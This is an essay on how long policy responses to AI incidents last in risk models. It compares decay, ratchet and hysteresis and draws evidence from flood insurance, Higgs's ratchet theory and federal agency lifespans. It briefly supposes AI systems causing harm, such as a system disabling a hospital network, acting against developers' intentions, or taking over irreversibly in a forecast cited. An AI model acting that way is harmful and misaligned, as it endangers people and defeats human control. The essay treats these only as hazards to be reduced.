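# How long policy responses last in models of AI risk: decay, ratchet and hysteresis

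## Policy responses and cumulative risk: the basic concepts

Models of AI risk estimate the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, within some period. Some hold society's behaviour fixed. Others let governments and companies respond to an accident or a dangerous new capability with rules that reduce the danger. A modeller who includes such responses also makes an assumption, explicitly or by default, about how long they last.

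Suppose that an AI system disables a hospital network for several days. Researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful but limited event like this, which they expect to prompt protective action. Within a year, the legislature requires developers to let outside experts test every comparable system before release. In one future, the requirement lapses after five years, when few voters remember the hospitals. In another, it is still in force after thirty years, supported by an agency and a testing industry. In a third, it survives several attempts at repeal and ends only after a long calm, when public worry has fallen far below the level that led to the law. Nobody can tell these futures apart on the day after the vote, but they differ in how much risk the law removes over the decades.

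### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard, cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period, and it equals 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes H = 0.12, so the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The risk is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The difference between H and the risk widens as H grows, and when H is 1.39 the risk is 75 percent.

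Hazards add up over time and probabilities do not, which is why policy enters a model most easily through the hazard rate. If a set of measures cuts the hazard rate by a fraction P(t) at time t, the remaining hazard is

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × (1 − P(t)),

where λ₀ is the hazard without any measures. Summing λ(t) over the period gives H, and H gives the risk. Everything about how long a response lasts sits in the shape of P(t).

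Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, draw the same sum as the area under a "hazard curve". They call this area cumulative risk. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Their model also shows how much depends on the horizon, the length of time over which a modeller adds up risk. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the area under the whole curve is finite, so the hazard has to fall towards zero. If the hazard instead settles at any fixed positive level, catastrophe is certain given unlimited time, and a response that lowers the hazard for a decade only postpones the catastrophe. Over thirty years, the same response could be worth a great deal.

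State hazard is danger from AI that builds up with time spent at a capability level, because a model can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it is in use. Slower development increases state hazard by extending the time spent at each level. Step hazard is danger that builds up with each advance in capability, because a newly trained, stronger model has properties that nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast.

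The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state hazard and treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step hazard. Gan's model assumes that AI hazard is split equally between the two kinds, which is not a measured value. The split matters for duration because a pause in development removes step hazard only while the pause lasts, and state hazard from models already in use continues throughout.

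### Attention, rules and protection

A policy response function is the rule in a model that turns perceived danger or incidents into protective measures over time. The rule can be stated in a sentence. For example, IFP, a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that "pacing" AI should mean an if-then rule under which, if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, incentives move computing power and staff from the risky work to safer uses.

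A model can also be a set of equations. Beckage et al. (2018), in *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change*, joined a climate model to a model of public behaviour. A warmer world brings more extreme events, which enter a stock of remembered events and leave it at a rate that the modellers set through a "time to forget". The remembered events shape how risky people think climate change is, perceived risk shapes emissions, and emissions feed back into temperature. According to *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a later model of the same type, the functional form of the step from events to behaviour is not known, which hampers prediction. AI researchers have far fewer incidents to learn from than climate researchers have extreme events.

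"Society responds" can refer to public attention, to formal rules, or to the protection those rules deliver, and modellers often merge them.

Attention usually fades first. The economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of public concern as an issue-attention cycle. Beckage et al. cite evidence that the effect of an extreme event on perceived risk wears off, both in people's judgements after hurricanes and in house prices after floods. Some epidemic models include this fading. In *Interplay between risk perception, behaviour, and COVID-19 spread* (2021), people react to the number of intensive-care patients, and figures from a few days ago count for more than older ones. *Could society itself spiral into a Lorenz-like chaos* (2025) has one equation for perceived infection, which declines when no new events reinforce it, and another for social memory, which grows as people live through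 danger. Attention may therefore have both a fast and a slow component.

Rules behave differently, because a law normally stays in force until someone repeals it. The exception is a law with a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it. Existing laws therefore tend to persist, and the economic historian Robert Higgs based his ratchet account of government growth on what crises leave behind. A law's content also affects how long it lasts. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, note that some programmes, such as Social Security and Medicare in the United States, create beneficiaries and organisations that defend them, while others provoke opposition that may end in formal revision.

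Protection is the fraction by which the measures in force cut the hazard rate at a given moment. It can shrink even if the text of the law stays the same. Galvin and Hacker call this policy drift, in which a rule's effects change because legislators do not update it as circumstances change. For example, a minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation buys less as prices rise, and a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors enforces the rules less thoroughly as the number of businesses it oversees grows.

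A limit on AI training can lose its protective effect unusually quickly, even if legislators renew it. Many proposals restrict training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that, on the day a ban takes effect, the least compute that can train a dangerous model is ten times the limit. Developers could train such a model legally after about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. Legislators could lower the limit, but that would mean supervising ever smaller groups of chips, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

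A fixed threshold can also come to cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median projection of 165 models above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the last. The two findings are compatible because more models exceed the threshold as developers spend more, while models below it become more capable as algorithms improve. The number of regulated models is therefore a poor measure of protection. Safeguards can also stop working. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes AI incidents in phases borrowed from epidemiology, and allows for a type of incident to go from "mitigated" back to "unmitigated" when this happens.

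### The forms a response can take

Let P₀ be the protection just after the response to an incident begins, and t the number of years since then.

Decay is a response whose protection shrinks with time unless something renews it. The simplest version has a constant half-life T, the time in which the response loses half its protection:

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(−t/T).

With a half-life of five years, measures that at first cut the hazard by 40 percent cut it by 20 percent after five years and by 10 percent after ten. A single law usually ends on a particular day rather than fading, so the smooth curve makes more sense as an average over many possible histories. If a law has the same chance of repeal every year, about 13 percent, its expected protection follows this curve. Using the average path gives the correct expected cumulative hazard but slightly overstates the risk, because 1 − e^(−H) rises more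 slowly as H grows.

A ratchet is a response that can grow but does not shrink. If R(s) is the protection that the concern felt at time s would produce on its own, then

P(t) = the largest value of R(s) at any time s up to t.

Under a ratchet, protection stays at P(t) = P₀ after one incident if no others follow. A worse incident raises the level, and no length of calm lowers it. Laws can ratchet while protection decays, because they go unrepealed while drift reduces the protection they provide. The permanence of statutes is therefore not enough to establish a ratchet in P(t).

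Between these lies decay to a floor, where the floor is the part of a response that remains after the rest has decayed:

P(t) = P_floor + (P₀ − P_floor) × 2^(−t/T).

In the hospital example, mandatory testing might fade while the duty to report incidents and a small agency stay. Setting the floor to zero gives pure decay, and setting it equal to P₀ gives the flat path of a ratchet after a single incident, so a modeller who is unsure which form applies can vary just the floor.

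Hysteresis means that whether a policy is in force depends on the history of public concern as well as its current level, because a measure ends at a lower level of concern than the one that started it. If concern is measured from 0 to 100, for example, legislators might adopt a rule at 70 and repeal it at 30. At 50, the rule is in force if concern has fallen from 80, but not if it has only risen from 20. The rule has no fixed half-life, because it lasts until concern falls to the lower threshold, and another incident before then can restart the wait.

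Some AI proposals have a similar structure but a different condition for ending the policy. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume it only once they have reached set safety thresholds. As written, the scheme would keep the pause in place even if public worry vanished in the meantime.

### Durations that nobody wrote down

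A modeller can replace all of these formulas with one number, such as "society's response halves the cumulative hazard", but that number still depends on how long the response lasts. Over thirty years of constant hazard, a rule that halves the danger throughout and a perfect ban that ends after fifteen years reduce H by the same amount. The single number cannot distinguish them, and it becomes wrong for at least one of them if the horizon changes. If the hazard rises over time, as most people who worry about AI expect, the early ban reduces H by less than the lasting rule.

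*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a worked example of the "takeoff" from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to around 40 percent, which the group translates into roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies at that rate reach in about 17 months. The 40 percent figure therefore depends on the cap holding for roughly the whole takeoff, without assessors and officials tiring of it or giving way to the companies.

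To put the same 40 percent into equations, Gan had to choose a time path, and he chose a different one, a 12-month pause at the start followed by development at full speed. In his version, the safety knowledge gained during the pause persists and keeps reducing the hazard of every later model. He labels this mapping an assumption. The same published number therefore fits both a regime that must be enforced every month and a one-year interruption with permanent benefits. The difference matters only when we ask what happens if enforcement stops early.

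An assumption about rationality can also determine how long a policy response lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let an ideal planner choose at each moment how much consumption to give up for safety, given current technology and the value of the future. They call this optimal policy "history-independent". Past incidents do not affect it, the model has no elections that could overturn it, and once the planner begins to sacrifice consumption, policy only grows stricter as society gets richer. This is a reasonable benchmark for what a society should do. Used as a forecast, however, it implies that the response never fades, although no equation in the model describes persistence.

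In other work, the duration is explicit. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so a reader can ask whether two governments would keep that up for ten years. Beckage et al. varied the persistence of responses to climate change across 766,656 simulations. Without any behavioural response, their model warms by 4.9 °C by 2100. Responses that people can quickly undo, such as turning down a thermostat or driving less, left warming between 4.8 and 5.0 °C. Lasting responses, such as insulation and regulation, widened the range to between 3.4 and 6.2 °C, with the upper end coming from runs in which weak social norms pushed emissions up. The persistence of the measures mattered much more than how quickly people forgot extreme events, which made little difference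 except in the most extreme runs. These results are outputs of one model, not observations.

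## Responses that fade as attention moves on

The best-known argument that responses fade is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) described in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay on how long Americans would keep worrying about pollution. He thought that alarm about most domestic problems rises and falls with only a loose connection to how bad the problems are at the time.

### The five stages of the cycle

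Experts may worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. According to Downs, conditions are usually far worse in this "pre-problem" stage than when the public takes an interest. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, then bring on the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People expect the problem to be solved soon and press politicians to promise a solution.

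In the third stage, people learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups, because the problem often comes from arrangements that millions of people like. For example, cars cause smog and traffic jams, but drivers keep buying them. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines as a result. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and some get bored. By then, another issue has usually reached its own second stage and draws attention away.

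These causes of decline would produce different curves. Competition from other issues comes closest to a constant half-life. If a newer issue has a one-in-three chance of taking over each year, the probability that the old one still leads halves every 1.7 years, whatever people think of its merits. Reactions to cost follow a different pattern, because people discover the cost once, and a cheap measure may never provoke a reaction. A duty to report AI incidents costs most voters nothing, whereas a cap on computing power could raise the price of products they use every day. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one half-life of "public concern" to every measure in a model.

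In the fifth, "post-problem" stage, the issue gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals. By then the government may have created agencies, programmes and policies. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often still have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created early in the War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty was no longer a central public issue. He thought many of its programmes had succeeded, though with far less money than a decisive reduction in poverty would need. He also wrote that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than problems the public has yet to discover. In the notation used above, this is decay to a floor, and the underfunded agency suggests a floor well below P₀.

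Anthony Downs did not expect public attention to fade from every issue. It tends to fade from problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that have no lasting power to excite. The urban riots of the 1960s held attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply afterwards. A limited AI accident would probably meet the first two conditions, since it would harm few people and involve a technology that many use. Whether it met the third would depend on how soon the next accident came.

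### A test on federal agencies

Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his impressions, not on counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for it in data in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, but first noted that the theory does not specify whether governments act before or after the public discovers the cost of solving the problem. If they act before, the enthusiasm has already produced agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct" when interest falls. If they wait, they may leave nothing behind. The same surge of alarm could therefore leave a large lasting response or none, depending on how fast the legislature moved.

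Peters and Hogwood then coded changes in the structure of the US federal government from March 1933 to July 1982, using the official Government Manual. They classed each of the 2,071 events they found as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replaces another) or a termination (an organisation closes without replacement). Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, and energy and the environment in the 1970s. After a burst of new organisations, much of the activity consisted of reworking them. In commerce, successions rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

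To test the fifth stage, Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak decade. The comparison covered only defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, because areas that peaked in the first or last decade of the data had no earlier or later period to compare. Activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that the cycle is asymmetric, because activity falls from its peak but stays above its earlier low level. The number of new organisations also tended to be higher after the peak, so the result does not come only from reshuffling old ones.

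The 66 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The article does not show the calculation, and its "decades" differ in length. The first covers less than seven years and the last covers twelve and a half, which makes the "after" counts look larger than the "before" counts. Education's total activity peaked in the 1970s, so it has no "after" period. Housing peaked in the 1940s but is missing from the five. Dividing the article's counts by the number of years in each period gives more mixed results.

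| Policy area | Peak decade | Events per year before the peak | Events per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The increases in defence and international affairs are weak evidence about the cycle, which is a theory of domestic problems. Peters and Hogwood doubt that a world war could fade from attention in the same way. Activity doubled in welfare and fell in the other two domestic areas, but it stayed well above zero in all three. The "before" figures are also an imperfect baseline, because the data begin with the New Deal, when the government set up new organisations for housing and welfare.

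Organisational change is a better guide to political interest than budgets are, because it takes a deliberate, datable act, often a law. Spending can grow on its own as more people qualify for a benefit. But officials can move an office to another department without changing what it does, and policy can change without any reorganisation, as happened when the Army Corps of Engineers took on environmental aims.

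The larger problem for measuring duration is that the count includes only changes. An agency that keeps the same task for forty years, which Peters and Hogwood call "maintenance", adds nothing to the total, while closing an agency adds one event. The data therefore track how often the government returned to a subject, not how many rules stayed in force or how much those rules protected anyone.

The same article compares these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Total activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four. In welfare, activity peaked before public concern. Data by decade are too coarse to estimate a lag in years, let alone a half-life.

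The cycle blurs a distinction that Gupta (2015) draws between attention and opinion. Someone may believe that global warming is harmful and caused by people, yet rarely think or talk about it. Resources for the Future, a US research institute, found this pattern when it reviewed a decade of environmental polling. Pollution, the issue that prompted the theory, had largely vanished from answers about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. In a January 1996 poll that Resources for the Future reported later, 12 percent of Americans named air and water pollution among their main worries and 47 percent named crime, even though concern for the environment had by then become nearly universal.

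The cycle therefore supports decay to a floor better than decay to nothing, which leaves out the fifth stage. The floor it supports consists of some residual attention, lasting opinion and surviving agencies. None of the evidence so far gives the floor's height as a fraction of P₀, which refers to protection rather than to attention, opinion or agencies.

### Fading after floods

Measuring a decline year by year requires many similar shocks that hit some places and not others, which American floods provide. The federal government created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 and sets its prices, which do not rise for a home that has flooded. Owners decide every year whether to buy or renew a policy, so a jump in purchases after a flood most likely means that people have changed their minds about the danger.

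*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) follows 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. For every flood that the president declared a disaster, it compares the number of flood insurance policies per head in each surrounding year with the number in the year before the flood. The comparison removes fixed differences between communities and anything that affected a whole state in a given year. If the timing of the floods was random, the remaining difference is the effect of the flood.

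The number of flood insurance policies per head showed no trend before a flood. It rose by 8 percent in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9 percent above the starting level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the same spike and decline followed. Costly and less costly floods had nearly the same effect.

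If responses to AI incidents work like this, a modeller should not assume that a warning shot ten times as damaging produces a much larger or longer reaction. The analogy is loose, though, because the median disaster in this study cost only 20 dollars per resident, and people might respond differently to a new kind of catastrophe than to another flood.

News coverage spread the response. Local television stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods in years when part of their area had flooded. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did, and the effect lasted six years. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded place had a very different flood history. Gallagher found this surprising because such a flood carries little information about their own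 risk.

He explains the decline with a model of how people learn about a rare event. A homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

E[p] = (S + α) / (N + α + β),

where S is the number of floods remembered, N is the number of years remembered, and α and β express what the homeowner believed at the start. Homeowners who used the full record would weigh all years equally, and after decades of data one more flood would hardly change the estimate. That version predicts a smaller jump and a slower decline than the insurance data show. The fit improves if a year that lies k years back counts only δ^k, with δ below 1.

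With this discount, N settles at a constant value and the contribution of any one flood is multiplied by δ every year. The model therefore has the constant half-life that the simple decay formula assumes, equal to ln 0.5 / ln δ years. For example, a δ of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 years.

The decline may be due to migration rather than forgetting, since people who experienced the flood may move away and newcomers may know nothing of it. Gallagher could not observe individual households, and his evidence is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed near its higher level in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. Yet the decline was not significantly different between counties with high and low migration. A version of his model in which people learn only from floods that happened while they lived in the county can reproduce the pattern without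 any forgetting. The same ambiguity would arise in a legislature, where support for a law passed after an AI accident could fade because members change their minds or because they retire.

### From a series to a half-life

To estimate a half-life, first subtract the level that would have held without the event. If A(0) is what remains at the peak and A(t) is what remains t years later, then

T = t × ln 2 / ln(A(0) / A(t)).

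In the flood study, the effect peaks at 9 percent and is too small to distinguish from zero nine years later. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so the half-life formula needs a positive value for the later year. An estimate usually stops being distinguishable from zero when it falls to about twice its standard error. In the version of the analysis that covers 1980 to 2007, the standard error for the year of the flood was 1.2 percentage points. If it was similar nine years later, the effect would have fallen to about 2.4 percent, which implies a half-life of 4.7 years. If it had grown to 2 points, the half-life would be 7.7 years.

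"Back to baseline after nine years" is therefore compatible with a half-life of five to eight years. It is also compatible with a response that never falls below perhaps a quarter of its peak, because the data are too noisy to show a remainder of that size. Using nine years as the half-life in a model would overstate how long the response lasts, while setting the response to zero after nine years could miss what was left.

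A second series follows individual flood insurance policies. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported figures that the economist Howard Kunreuther had presented on the 841,000 new policies of 2001. Owners kept 73 percent of them for at least a year, a third for at least four years and a fifth for at least eight. The formula gives a half-life of 2.2 years for the first year alone, but 5.4 years between the fourth and eighth years. Because the estimated half-life gets longer over the series, a single exponential is the wrong shape, and decay to a floor fits much better.

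| Years since purchase | Policies still in force | Pure decay, half-life 2.2 years | Decay to a floor of 17%, half-life 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| 4 | one third | 28% | 33% |
| 8 | one fifth | 8% | 20% |

The values for years four and eight determine the floor curve's two parameters, so only the first year tests the curve, and there it comes within about a percentage point. Three rounded numbers can't prove that a floor exists. The same curve would appear if some owners always cancel early and the rest cancel very slowly, in which case the apparent floor would sink over the following decades. The difference hardly matters for a model with a ten-year horizon, but it could matter a great deal over fifty years.

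Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program*, analysed the program's whole portfolio from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median new policy lasted between two and four years, so half of new policies lapsed within that time. This is shorter than the five to eight years above because it counts every policy that an owner drops, including those of people who sell their homes, while the community figures allow new buyers to replace those who leave. It also includes policies whose purchase was not prompted by a flood.

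House prices provide a third measure, because buyers who fear floods pay less for a house on a floodplain. The size of the discount indicates how much they are thinking about the danger. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma report a study of Dougherty County, Georgia, where a major flood in 1994 lowered the price of floodplain houses and the discount vanished four to six years later. If it shrank by the same amount each year, half of it was gone in two to three years.

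None of these series tracks changes in rules. The insurance program stayed in force throughout, as did a legal requirement that new buildings with federally backed loans carry flood insurance. Gallagher notes that officials did not widely enforce the requirement and calculates that 97 percent of homeowners who bought insurance did so by choice.

House prices measure attention, and insurance purchases measure what people pay to do while their attention lasts. The series do not measure protection in the sense used for P(t), because insurance pays for flood damage but does not make a flood less likely.

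A comparable series for finance might count the enforcement cases a regulator brings each year after a crash. For epidemics, it might track yearly preparedness spending minus its pre-outbreak trend. Both would measure protection more directly than house prices do, but would be harder to interpret, because crashes and pandemics are few and a national crisis leaves no unaffected region for comparison.

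The flood half-lives of two to eight years are a plausible starting point for AI measures that need a fresh decision every year, such as a company's voluntary testing or the budget of an oversight body, because a flood insurance policy also ends unless its owner pays again. They would probably overstate the decay of a law's text, which stays in force unless legislators repeal it.

Gallagher suggests changing the default so that flood insurance contracts run for several years or renew automatically, which would make the higher level of insurance just after a flood last longer. He thinks homeowners would probably be better off, since most seem to buy too little. But he adds that some may overreact at first, given how readily people responded to floods that provided little information about their own risk. Such contracts would also prolong any overreaction.

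## Responses that persist after the crisis

Laws and agencies can last much longer than a homeowner's worry about floods. Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises change government permanently. His main evidence came from the United States in the two world wars and the Great Depression.

### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs divided each episode into five stages: government grows at its normal rate, expands suddenly when the crisis begins, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then returns to normal growth. The shrinking is incomplete and leaves government larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its old rate. Higgs added that this gap must last indefinitely, because if it closed after some years, the crisis would have been only a temporary disturbance.

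Higgs's ratchet is decay to a floor, unlike the strict ratchet defined earlier, in which protection never falls. Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national income before a war and 30 percent at its height, when the old trend would have given 11 percent. Years later, spending settles at 16 percent, when the trend would have given 12. The war added 19 points at its peak and 4 points permanently, about a fifth as much. In this example, a modeller who cites Higgs and then holds P(t) at P₀ would overstate the lasting response almost fivefold.

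Higgs cared more about the scope of government, the range of decisions over which it has authority, than about its spending. A wartime government grows when it hires soldiers at market wages, but if it drafts them it also gains a new power. Higgs thought that officials choose commands over purchases because commands hide from voters the costs that taxes would reveal. Downs expected people to lose interest in a problem once they learned what solving it would cost, so a measure with hidden costs should last longer. Mandatory testing of AI systems hides its costs better than a publicly funded safety programme does, because developers pay for the tests and pass on the cost in ways that customers rarely notice.

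### Why measures outlast the crisis

Higgs notes in the encyclopedia article *Government Growth* that wartime powers tended to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, dates from the New Deal. A court ruling can outlast the measure it approved, because judges treat it as a precedent when the government next claims a similar power.

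Agencies also acquire defenders, because their staff want to keep their jobs and their clients want to keep the service. A few people gain a lot from the agency while millions each pay a little, so the beneficiaries have more reason to organise. Higgs accepted this argument but thought it incomplete. It does not explain why judges changed their reading of the Constitution, and an ambitious politician could make a career of exposing wasteful agencies. If none does, the public may accept what the agencies do.

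Companies that opposed a rule may come to support it after they have paid to comply. Suppose a testing law requires each AI developer to spend 50 million dollars setting up tests and 5 million a year running them. Blocking the law would save a developer 55 million dollars in the first year. Repealing it five years later would save only 5 million a year and would let new competitors enter the market without paying the 50 million. An established developer may then prefer to keep the law. The effect would be weaker if each new model needed a new kind of test, because developers would have to pay the large setup cost again.

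Higgs gave most weight to changed beliefs. People who live through emergency controls learn that some of the consequences they feared did not follow. For example, the United States still held elections on schedule while the government rationed goods. According to Higgs, many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had changed their minds after fifteen years of depression and war, and in 1946 Congress committed the federal government to managing the economy. He also pointed to careers. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), he quotes the historian Godfrey Hodgson on young Americans who served in government during the Second World War, took their contacts and attitudes back to their law offices and classrooms, and influenced foreign policy for decades.

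Some of these mechanisms would last longer than others. Congress can close an agency in a single session, but a belief formed in a crisis may last as long as the generation that holds it.

### Did crises cause the growth?

To measure Higgs's gap, an economist has to estimate how large government would have become without the crisis. Suppose that spending was 10 percent of national income before a ten-year crisis and 15 percent afterwards. If the share had been growing by 2 percent a year, it would have reached 12.2 percent anyway, so the crisis added 2.8 points. At 4 percent a year, it would have reached 14.8 percent, so the crisis added only 0.2 points. Whether the data show a ratchet therefore depends on the assumed trend.

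Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US data since 1800. The raw figures seem to show ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for serial correlation (the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the previous year's), Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression. Both were closely tied to a rise in the underlying growth rate early in the twentieth century. He concluded that the question was why the trend had become so much steeper.

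Real federal spending per person was almost the same in 1895 as in 1870, at $79.56 and $79.76 in 1990 dollars (Holcombe 1996). It began to grow in the later 1890s, before either world war. In *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, Holcombe (1997) dates the modern period of growth to the Progressive Era, the years of political reform before the First World War. He thinks the federal government would probably be about as large today if Franklin Roosevelt had never been president.

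Another reading is that the Depression was the turning point and wars were temporary shocks. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote in Econlib's *Government Spending* that American spending used to rise in wars and then fall slowly back to its old level, until a rapid, steady increase began in the second quarter of the twentieth century. He knew of no accepted explanation. Holcombe's tests support this reading only in part, since the First World War also passes them. Both the Depression and the Second World War fell in the second quarter of the century, so we cannot tell from the timing of the increase which of them changed the trend.

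Sweden has been the favourite counterexample to Higgs. In a passage that Econlib (2014) reprinted, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. The economist Bryan Caplan replied that despite Sweden's neutrality, its government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Swedish spending then returned to its long-run trend, which contradicts Higgs. Caplan instead saw the trend change in the 1930s and spending fall only partway back after the war.

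The spending figures in Higgs's encyclopedia article support Cowen on the main point. Swedish government spending rose from 16.5 percent of GDP in 1937 to 31.0 percent in 1960 and 60.1 percent in 1980. About two-thirds of the increase came between 1960 and 1980, a period without a war or a depression. An earlier crisis could still have helped make this later growth possible, but the figures do not show that one did.

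The economist Warren Samuels made a more basic objection, arguing that Higgs relied on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, misunderstood how far economic command and control extends, and neglected alternative explanations. Economists who disagree about what counts as government control cannot agree on how much a crisis added to it. For AI, the equivalent problem is deciding whether an agency that publishes safety guidance has any protective power.

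In the History News Network post, Higgs replied that most of his fellow economists had mistaken his hypothesis for a claim about spending alone, when the most important legacies of a crisis are institutions and beliefs. He also rejected treating crises as outliers around a trend, because each crisis alters the trend that follows. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because a return of spending to its old path no longer counts against it and statisticians have no agreed measure of authority or belief.

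The Independent Institute's journal, *The Independent Review*, returned to the ratchet in a 2025 symposium. Hall and Yonk (2025) open *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* with figures that illustrate the difference between size and scope. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, growing more slowly than the population. The Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages to 90,402 in 2023. Page counts are a poor measure of the rules in force, however, because repeals also take up pages.

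One of the symposium's four papers follows American nuclear weapons through two successive crises, Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. It argues that ideology caused the arsenal to shrink from the mid-1960s onward. A theory that uses ideology to explain both growth and decline cannot predict which will happen unless someone measures the ideology beforehand. Another paper describes US-China relations since the 1970s as a two-sided ratchet, in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other and makes retreat harder.

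Policy responses to AI could outlast a crisis, but that would not necessarily make anyone safer. If two governments reacted to each other by building stronger military AI, their lasting response would raise the hazard rate. As Hall and Yonk describe them, the four papers extend Higgs's model and apply it to new cases. They do not settle Holcombe's question about the trend.

### How long agencies and programmes live

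Records of individual agencies avoid the problem of the missing trend, because an agency either exists or does not. An early count by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, published in 1976, found that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman's sample excluded agencies created after 1923 that had closed by 1973. This exclusion made agencies look more durable than they were.

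Lewis instead followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. (The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent.) Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 closed, or 57 percent. Over roughly 6,300 agency-years, that is a closure rate of 3.6 percent a year.

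Programmes, the activities that agencies run, have a separate survival record. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports work by Christopher Berry and William Howell on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. During its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of being altered or ended, and a 1 percent chance of being ended.

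| Source | Sample | Event | Rate per year | Half-life if the rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 agencies, none meant to be temporary | Agency closes | 3.6% | 19 years |
| Lewis | 426 agencies | Agency closes | 3.8% | 18 years |
| UChicago News | 2,059 programmes, first ten years | Programme changes or ends | 4–5% | 14–17 years |
| UChicago News | 2,059 programmes, first ten years | Programme ends | 1% | 69 years |

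The half-lives are simple conversions of the rates, and the two agency rows mostly cover the same agencies. Even the shortest half-life is well above the two to eight years in the flood data. Carpenter and Lewis also list a median survival time of 12 years, but they probably counted agencies still open in 1997 as having closed then, which makes the median too low.

The death rate changes as agencies age, however. In a 1967 book on bureaucracy, Downs argued that an agency becomes less likely to die as it gets older. Carpenter and Lewis proposed a different pattern, based on how politicians learn. A politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will be competent or loyal, and finds out mainly through rare, visible failures. Closing the agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, so the politician waits for strong evidence. Closures should therefore be rare at first, become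 more common as failures accumulate, and then decline because most of the surviving agencies are good enough to keep, some of them permanently.

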